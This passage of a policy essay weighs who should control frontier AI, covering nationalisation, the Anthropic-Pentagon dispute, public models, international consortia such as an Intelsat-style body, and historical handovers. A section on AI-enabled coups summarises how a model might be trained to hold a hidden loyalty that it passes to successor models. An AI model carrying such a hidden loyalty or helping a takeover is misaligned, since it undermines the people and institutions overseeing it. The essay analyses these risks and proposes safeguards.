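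The staff are the hardest part to acquire. With the model weights and enough computing power, officials could run the existing models immediately, but they would need the laboratory's researchers to build new ones, and Congress cannot order those researchers to stay. They could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and rivals abroad would have good reason to recruit from a nationalised laboratory. The government could instead own the laboratory and pay a contractor to run it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with much of its nuclear research. That would keep more of the staff, but many of the same managers would still make the daily decisions.

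### When the state is the owner

The main objection to state ownership is that governments can abuse it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the calls were always wrong. The government's conflicts of interest and its treatment of Anthropic are more specific evidence for the objection.

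Even a small stake gives the government a reason to go easy on a company. DeHaven notes that the government already buys from AI developers, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios makes a similar point about model releases. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The federal budget could easily absorb that loss, but a politician who had promised voters a dividend might find it harder to accept.

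In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

The government relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that officials had violated the Constitution by using one designation to punish Anthropic for its speech, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

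The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change how a weapon behaves, but a developer needs the same ability to stop its model from spying on citizens for whoever is in office. If the state had owned Anthropic, officials could have ended the dispute by replacing a manager, and no separate company would have existed to sue them.

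Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy, which is a good reason for Congress to write the limits. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would apply to both private and public models, and neither a chief executive nor a general would decide the matter alone. Until such a law exists, nationalisation would remove one of the few parties that have refused to allow this use.

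### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine a much worse form of abuse, using AI to seize a country, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. People attempting a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would make human cooperation unnecessary.

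The analysis describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone working at an AI developer could train a model to secretly serve one person, and the model could pass that loyalty on to its successors if it helped build them. A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, perhaps for months, and use them to plan a takeover or break into military networks.

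Private ownership also carries risks, because company executives could attempt all of this too. An executive with a secretly loyal model is a threat to a country whose army uses it. But executives don't command an army, and a president who wants to misuse a private model needs the company's help or has to force the company to comply. Nationalisation would put the model and the army under the same person's control. Merging the developers into one state project would also remove rival laboratories, whose systems might otherwise detect a hidden loyalty or help defend against an attack.

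Forethought's proposed protections include training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, having outsiders test the models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. These protections would need to be in place before a state took over a laboratory, because officials with sole control would have little reason to add them.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so Forethought argues from how past coups succeeded or failed, and any estimate of how likely one is remains uncertain. The argument requires only that at some point in the institution's life, one leader, not necessarily an unusually wicked one, wants to stay in power and has the means to do so.

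### A model built in public

*Take Back the Future* (2024), by Common Wealth, a British think tank that wants more democratic control of AI, is wary of state ownership for a related reason: governments have used new technology to extend surveillance and military power. It favours many kinds of owner. Governments could build public computing centres, give preferential access to organisations that meet conditions on ownership and governance, and fund open models that anyone can build on.

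In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The data excludes websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection and includes text in more than 1,000 languages.

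A Swiss hospital can run Apertus on its own machines, where no vendor can cut off access or rewrite the model's rules. Researchers can inspect Apertus's training data, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. A public laboratory can also build tools the market neglects. For example, Common Wealth says landlords can expect AI tools for screening tenants, but tenants are less likely to get tools for spotting abusive landlords.

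The most valuable result may be a staff who have trained a large model themselves. They would be much better placed to tell whether a company's safety test is serious, and a public agency could hire them or ask their advice. This would partly answer the argument that only the companies understand the technology.

But Apertus gives the public no power over private developers. If one of them released the hospital model from the earlier example, a hospital that used only Apertus would be as exposed as its neighbours, because the danger comes from the model the attackers use. A good public model could take customers from a careless company, but the company would still decide what to release.

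Apertus is also small. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold at which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would apply.

Closing the gap would be very expensive. Zinner reports that Anthropic had commitments of about $70.7 billion falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than half of the Swiss federal government's annual budget. A larger country or a group of countries could afford it, and could give the laboratory a long-term charter and its own income to protect it from ministers, somewhat as Britain does with the BBC.

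A public laboratory that did catch up would have to decide whether to publish its model's weights. Publishing Apertus was fairly safe because the model is not very capable. If the laboratory published a frontier model, anyone could remove its safeguards, and no government could recall the copies. If it kept the weights secret, its directors would have the same powers over training, release and access that Anthropic's executives have now, and the public would need an independent body to oversee those directors.

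## Can governments hand control to an international institution?

None of the bills in Congress could stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a dangerous model. An international institution might, but only if China agreed to it. Governments would also have to hand over powers that most of them don't yet have. The US government can't reliably promise that Anthropic will respect a limit on training until Congress passes a law imposing one. Control would have to move twice, from companies to governments and then to the institution.

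The main proposals fall into three designs, which differ in how much governments would give up.

| Design | Model | What governments give up | Who trains the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Secrecy about AI computing, and the freedom to exceed agreed limits | Companies and governments, within the limits |
| Shared laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics centre | Money and staff, and in some versions the right to train such systems at home | The laboratory's own scientists |
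| Jointly owned developer | Intelsat, a satellite consortium | Money, and the right to train such systems separately | Companies working for the consortium |

### An inspectorate

The IAEA inspects nuclear reactors but doesn't own them. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and film it to check that none goes missing. If they find cheating, the agency's 35-country board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

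The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Chips suit this approach because only a handful of companies make them (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*).

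International inspection of AI would be harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, because the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to start with the two countries that are furthest ahead.

### A shared laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay according to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the scientists publish their results. Members can still build their own accelerators.

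*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) also proposes pooling scientists in one place, but would give their organisation a monopoly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Governments would outlaw training models above a set amount of computing anywhere except at MAGIC. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances. It argues that researchers without competitors could take the time to learn how to control a system before making it stronger.

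MAGIC would need an inspection body as well as a laboratory, because its monopoly on training would have to be enforced everywhere. Governments would therefore be very unlikely to agree on MAGIC if they couldn't agree on inspections.

### Intelsat, the jointly owned model

The United States founded Intelsat partly to stop one company from controlling a new technology. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, told regulators it wanted to build a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), officials expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries, but the government wanted a network that would win friends in the developing world during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. AT&T and other carriers could still own half of Comsat's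 shares.

Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement. Each member had a quota, based on its expected telephone traffic, that set its share of the satellites' cost, its share of the return and its number of votes.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the quotas. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Twelve smaller European members shared the other 9.9.

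Routine matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States, with 61 votes, could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the margin for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes, for a total of 69.5.

| Supporters | Votes | Important decision (73.5 needed) | After 60 days, for some decisions (69.5 needed) |
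|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

Britain's votes fell a tenth of a vote short of even the lower margin. Canada, Australia and Japan together met it exactly, and Washington had insisted on including them as a counterweight to Europe. The Europeans could delay a budget for 60 days by voting together, but then the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan could pass it without them. In practice members made most decisions unanimously, though they presumably all knew how the votes were divided.

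### How the United States lost its majority

The allies accepted these terms because the agreement was temporary and had to be renegotiated within a few years. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its voting article, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, let no member cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, the United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision, since with only two it could lose to the remaining 17.

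Quotas still depended on use, so the American share shrank as other countries used the satellites more. By 1996 the organisation had 139 member countries and the American share was 19%, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Members earned a 15.9% rate of return from 1973 to 1991, according to a Clinton-era White House paper.

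By then Intelsat had competitors. PanAmSat, a private company, began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Rivals complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits, and some of its members thought it made decisions too slowly. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change it, because they feared losing affordable service.

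Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. The next year Congress made its American licences depend on whether the privatisation met US conditions, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) lists Comsat as the largest owner, with 21.8%, while the next largest held 5.4%. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept its promises to poorer countries.

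Intelsat is decent evidence that a dominant country will accept a smaller share of control over time if it gets its way on the early decisions. But the United States expected its technical lead to shrink anyway, and it might not expect the same of its lead in AI.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

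The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan matters even more, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would need the consortium's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in Google's plan for an American regulator. The consortium would hire one or more existing developers to build its models, so the researchers could stay where they are.

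The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train such models themselves. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including the release of a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the first condition alone. The founders' agreement would then be the only check. Six of the nine founders would have to consent, so any four of America's eight partners could block a release.

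For the model that sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks, this would be a real improvement on the present arrangement. Four worried allied governments could keep the model off the market even if its developer or the White House objected. They would have less say over training, because starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions. Any safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes would still apply to the run.

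Forethought also plans for the possibility that the United States breaks the agreement. Half the computing would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The consortium would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six founders had to act together to unlock them. The encryption might not work, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the data centre might find a way to copy it then.

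Washington would have some reasons to join. Forethought projects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and partners could share that cost. Advanced chips can't yet be made without machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. Joining also wouldn't necessarily require a treaty and the two-thirds Senate vote it needs, since the United States joined Intelsat by an executive agreement that Congress had authorised.

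### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had about nine.

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It argued that inspection alone would fail, since countries running their own nuclear plants would always be tempted to cheat. So the report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. It also recommended spreading the plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no decisive advantage. Forethought's proposal would spread data centres for much the same reason.

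President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. Under the version he announced on June 14, countries that broke the rules would face guaranteed punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then work out controls. The veto would stay. On July 1, with the talks under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

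Each government had reason to worry about the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. On December 30 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet veto power kept the Security Council from adopting it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

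A more generous offer may not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already racing to build a bomb and might have rejected any inspection. The problem of who goes first would still arise with AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to bring China to a mutual agreement, but the threat could also convince Beijing that it needs its own AI even more.

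### What governments are doing now

The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither has any control over it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to respond. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel covers only non-military AI. It cannot inspect laboratories, and governments are free to ignore its reports.

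The United States opposed even this. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his country rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

Contacts between Washington and Beijing could matter more, because an agreement would cover most frontier developers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ahead of a dialogue planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty but that both sides should discuss how to moderate the speed of development. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for that kind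 of international pacing, according to the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The institute wants the two countries to start working together on verification measures. In June the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms-control agreement.

Amodei has suggested a treaty like those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years, and each side checked the other by satellite. Both countries kept their arsenals and took no orders from an outside body. A similar AI treaty could slow development, but it would not hand over control.

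SALT also limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. A limit on computing power would leave a similar loophole, because developers could look for training methods that get more out of the same chips.

Some doubt that China would honour a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce the rules in the United States while the Communist Party ignored them in China. This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on trust, and it is why Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed treaty. The argument is less persuasive if inspectors are present in the data centres, though they could still miss a hidden data centre.

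Time may be a bigger obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that "We don’t have that long." Governments can sometimes move faster. Intelsat went from an act of Congress to a signed agreement in two years, but its founders were allies and didn't have to inspect one another.

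### Would the institution become a target?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects that no existing institution could house a superintelligent system without inviting attack. He argues that major powers "will not sit idly by" while their adversaries develop a technology that promises a decisive military advantage.

If China's leaders learned that the United States and eight of its allies were months away from superintelligence, they might try to steal the weights, sabotage the power supply or bomb the data centres. The UN has no army of its own to prevent this. A military alliance could defend the site, but that would make the project look even more like a weapon.

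Forethought proposes making outsiders better off if they leave the project alone. Countries that agreed not to compete would get cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would never use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could also join. The money might help, but the promise is hard to believe because members could break it most easily once their AI was powerful enough for them to gain from doing so.

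Forethought's case is stronger against other ways of building the same system. China would have at least as much reason to attack a purely American project, and no ally could stop that project from being misused. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high if the United States builds superintelligence alone or if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and as low if governments halt development together. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt.

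Aguirre's objection therefore counts against building the system anywhere, which he opposes. It is much weaker against an inspectorate, which would have no system for others to steal or bomb. He wants hard limits on AI computing, backed in the longer term by international agreements like those that control the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Who would check a global monopoly?

A safety researcher who distrusts OpenAI can move to Anthropic, and a government that distrusts both can regulate them. If one institution trained all the most capable systems, staff who disagreed with it would have nowhere else to do the work, and no rival laboratory could check its models, which is also a problem with a single state project. Forethought gives this concentration of power as one of its main reasons for hesitating over the idea.

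MAGIC is more exposed to this problem than Forethought's consortium because it would train the models, develop the safety tests and help stop everyone else from competing. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a milder version of this conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. *Taking control* promises the world "democratic oversight" of MAGIC, but many governments are not democratic, so some reformers would add a global citizens' assembly.

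Supporters reply that a monopoly makes caution possible, because a developer with no close rival can stop for several months when a test goes badly. Forethought adds that partners who fear being shut out will insist on checks, and that the leaders of several democracies are unlikely to all want a dictatorship. Its proposed treaty would also be temporary, like Intelsat's first one. Members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

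Five years after AGI may be much too late to negotiate permanent terms for an AI consortium. Intelsat's smaller members could bargain in 1969 because the United States still needed them. By then, the country with half the AI consortium's data centres might no longer need its partners' money, chips or scientists. The partners would have a stronger position if members had to settle the permanent terms before the consortium trained AGI.

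A separate inspectorate, with its own budget and a right to enter the consortium's data centres, would also help. Some danger would remain, because somebody would still have to decide when a more powerful system was safe to build, and whoever decided that for the whole world would be hard to overrule. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium even under the halt they favour.

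## What happened when control of other technologies was handed over?

The Baruch Plan failed, but in the same year the United States decided to transfer its own atomic programme from the Army to civilians. Britain had already moved radio broadcasting from a company to a public corporation, and in 2016 the US government gave up its role in running the internet's address system. These three handovers went through, so they show how new institutions behave under pressure.

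### The internet's address system, 2014–2016

A computer finds a website by looking up the number assigned to the site's name. The lookup starts from the root zone file, which lists every ending, such as .org or .uk, and the machines that hold the records for each. Whoever controls the file could in principle cut a country's ending off from the rest of the internet.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, had coordinated this system since 1998 under contract to the US Commerce Department. The company Verisign edited the file, but only after the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had approved each change. These approvals were mostly a formality. The NTIA's real leverage over ICANN was that it could give the contract to someone else.

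American officials described this role as temporary from the start but kept it for 18 years. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 made the arrangement much harder to defend abroad. That October, the leaders of the main internet technical bodies called for ICANN to become global sooner. On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the engineers, companies, governments and user groups who already made internet policy together. It required the plan for the handover to support that way of making decisions, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of the people who relied on it, and keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that put governments in charge. Members of Congress insisted on this too, in statements that ICANN (2014) collected over the following weeks.

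NTIA asked ICANN to convene the people who would design the new system, although ICANN had an obvious interest in the result. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quotes Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University: "Like all organizations, ICANN wants to achieve autonomy and strengthen itself." He thought other forces in the internet community would have to keep it in check.

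A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities assembled the technical plan from proposals by the groups that use names, numbers and technical standards. A separate working group decided how to hold ICANN to account once the government could no longer threaten to move the contract. They delivered a joint plan in March 2016, after NTIA extended the contract by a year to give them time.

The working group responded by giving five of ICANN's constituent groups joint powers over its board. The groups represent regional address registries, managers of country domain endings, businesses and others concerned with general endings such as .com, individual users, and governments. Together they can reject a budget, block a change to the bylaws or remove a director. If four of the five agree, they can remove the whole board, and a Californian court can enforce the decision. Governments can take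 part in these decisions but cannot make any of them alone.

Congress delayed the handover through restrictions in spending bills. In September 2016 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argued that it would give authoritarian governments power over online speech, and tried unsuccessfully to block it in a bill to keep the government open. Days before the contract expired, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued, claiming that the administration was giving away public property without Congress's consent. On September 30 a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover, and the contract lapsed at midnight, two and a half years after the process began.

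### The sale of .org

The first hard test was the proposed sale of the Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org ending that many charities use. In November 2019 its owner, the non-profit Internet Society, announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020) gives the price as $1.13 billion. The registry managed 10.5 million names, whose owners could not easily move if prices rose. A few months earlier, ICANN had removed the cap on those prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Fadi Chehadé, who had led ICANN through most of the handover, was advising the buyer.

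ICANN maintained in December 2019 that it had no power to intervene, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked the registry for more information three times between December and April, according to its *Board Activities and Meetings*. On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, urged ICANN to refuse. The board withheld consent two weeks later.

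ICANN reached a decision that most charities wanted, but the new safeguards don't deserve much of the credit. The five groups never used their power to remove the board. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN may have weighed the risk of a lawsuit from Ethos against the risk of a fight with the attorney general. ICANN had left federal oversight, but it was still a Californian charity, and the attorney general's legal power over it probably mattered more than the community did.

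### The BBC, 1925–1927

The first BBC was the British Broadcasting Company, which radio manufacturers set up in 1922. The Post Office controlled the airwaves and did not want to license several competing stations, so it pressed the rival manufacturers to form one company. Only British manufacturers could own shares or appoint directors, according to The Caravan, an Indian magazine. The company's income came from half of listeners' licence fees and a 10% royalty on each radio sold. The government capped its dividend, but the owners made their profits from selling radios, which people bought because there were broadcasts to hear.

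The government had to decide what came next because the company's licence was due to expire on December 31, 1926, not because of a scandal. That November, the postmaster-general, William Mitchell-Thomson, told the House of Commons, "Four years ago it was a toy; to-day it is a power," according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He praised the company's managers but said that a system designed for broadcasting's early days would not suit it once it had matured.

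In 1925 the government had appointed a committee under the Earl of Crawford to design a replacement. In March 1926 it recommended a public corporation that would act as a trustee for the national interest. The committee wanted the governing board to consist of people "of judgment and independence, free of commitments". It opposed giving seats to manufacturers, musicians, teachers or any other interest, because members with divided loyalties might compromise or quarrel, and suggested that interest groups advise from separate committees. Ninety years later, ICANN's designers did the opposite and gave the power to organised interests, hoping that each would restrain the others.

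The shareholders got their money back at par, about £71,500 in all, and nothing for the future value of a service with more than two million paying households. In return, the company handed over its equipment and copyrights free of debt. John Reith, who ran the company and had argued for a public corporation, stayed on as chief executive, and the government expected nearly all the staff to transfer with him. The change took effect on January 1, 1927, about a year and a half after the committee's appointment, and listeners would barely have noticed it.

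A Royal Charter protected the new corporation. Ministers preferred this grant from the Crown to an act of Parliament because they did not want the BBC to look as if politicians controlled it. The charter ran for ten years and named five governors with five-year terms. A formula fixed the BBC's income. The Post Office kept 12.5% of the licence money for collecting it, and the BBC received 90% of the rest from the first million licences, 80% from the second million and 70% from the third. With 2.2 million licences at ten shillings each, that came to £805,000 a year. Ministers could not cut the payment over a programme they disliked, though either side could ask to revise the formula after two years.

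Ministers still held a good deal of power over the BBC. They chose its governors, could forbid it to broadcast any item or whole subject, and could take over the service in a national emergency. Mitchell-Thomson told the Commons that he would at once forbid the BBC to express editorial opinions or to broadcast talks on political, religious or industrial controversy. He thought the ban on controversial talks needed more public debate, and the government lifted it on a trial basis in 1928.

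### The General Strike

The best-known test of the BBC's independence came before it became a public corporation. In May 1926, two months after the Crawford Committee reported, a general strike stopped most newspapers for nine days and left radio as the main source of news. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, wanted the government to commandeer the BBC. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, preferred to leave Reith in charge.

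Unlike Churchill's government newspaper, Reith's bulletins carried statements from the strikers as well as the government. But Baldwin broadcast to the nation from Reith's house, while Reith refused airtime to Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour opposition leader, after the government objected. Reith also held back an appeal for compromise by the Archbishop of Canterbury until the strike was nearly over. He wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial."

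Reith could argue that defying the government would have been worse, since it had the legal power to take over the service and the BBC might have lost its independence for good. He also had to protect the handover, because the government had not yet accepted Crawford's plan. The minister responsible for broadcasting, Mitchell-Thomson, was also in charge of keeping essential services running during the strike. An institution is in a poor position to resist the government when its future depends on the government's next decision, which is a reason to finish a handover quickly once it has begun.

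The BBC became more independent with practice. During the Suez crisis in 1956, Anthony Eden's government put heavy pressure on it, but the BBC still broadcast the opposition leader's attack on the war. Over the previous 30 years, ministers' formal powers had changed much less than the political risk of using them.

### The American atomic programme, 1945–1947

The US Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. When the war ended, it still held the bombs, the plants and the laboratories. More than 50,000 people worked there for private contractors, and about 5,000 more worked directly for the Army.

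The Army had run the atomic programme in secret under wartime powers, so when the war ended the government had to decide who would control it. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to write. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission that could include serving officers. The science writer Daniel Garisto notes that people who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison.

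Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled by the Army's bill. They were unusually well placed to organise, because the Army had gathered them in a few laboratories where they knew one another. Scientists at the four main sites sent representatives to Washington, who planned to meet senators three times a week. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that heavy secrecy would damage science, and that the world would eventually need international control. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill, and many of his former staff were reluctant to oppose him.

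Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On December 20 Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill, and in February Truman wrote to him asking for a full-time, all-civilian commission (Truman Library, 1946). Groves objected that eminent people would not take a full-time job and that the armed forces should keep the bombs. According to *The McMahon Bill*, a short history of the episode, the Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946, and the House on July 20.

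The scientists got their civilian commission, but not the openness they wanted. After a spy scandal in Canada early in 1946, Congress added penalties for leaking atomic secrets, including death in the worst cases. It also gave the armed forces a liaison committee. If the committee disagreed with the commission, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could refer the dispute to the president.

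The Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947, 15 months after Truman had asked Congress for a law. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave it strong protections on paper. The president could dismiss its five members only for a good reason, as with the Federal Trade Commission at the time, and members could hold no other job. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it in quantity, and it could hire outside the normal civil service rules. But the first commissioners' terms all ended in August 1948, before the regular five-year terms began, so they would soon need the politicians' approval again to stay on.

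### Who would hold the bombs?

The commissioners started work before the Senate had confirmed them, and their opponents used the delay. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee accused the chairman, David Lilienthal, of communist sympathies. Lilienthal had previously run a public power authority, where he had stopped McKellar from handing out jobs to supporters. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes a month of bitter debate. On April 3 opponents tried to send the nominations back to committee and lost by 52 votes to 38. At that moment Lilienthal was in the White House, where Truman had just learned that the United States did not have a single assembled atomic bomb. The commission had put off some big decisions while awaiting confirmation.

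A more direct challenge came in 1948 during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for the armed forces to take custody of the atomic bombs. His officers argued that the people who would use a weapon in an emergency should store it and train with it. The director of Los Alamos replied that the weapons were complicated and changing fast, so his scientists had to keep inspecting them and replacing parts. Truman heard both sides on July 21 and decided two days later to keep the bombs in civilian custody.

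Hewlett and Duncan show that Lilienthal prepared skilfully for the meeting. He knew weeks beforehand that the president was on his side, and he helped choose the date. But the commission kept the bombs because the president agreed with it. Later presidents disagreed. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

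Civilian control also changed the purpose of the work less than the scientists had hoped. Lilienthal wanted to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, but military programmes took most of the commission's money for two decades (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the commission's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the commission to speed up work on it. The Army might have built much the same arsenal.

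### The three handovers compared

| | Internet naming | BBC | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held control? | US Commerce Department | Radio manufacturers | US Army |
| What forced the change? | An old promise, then the Snowden disclosures | An expiring licence | The end of the war |
| Who designed it? | Internet groups, on US conditions | A government committee | Congress, under pressure from scientists |
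| How long did it take? | Two and a half years | About a year and a half | 15 months |
| What protected the new body? | Its community can remove the board | A charter and a fixed share of licence money | Fixed terms and ownership of the plants |
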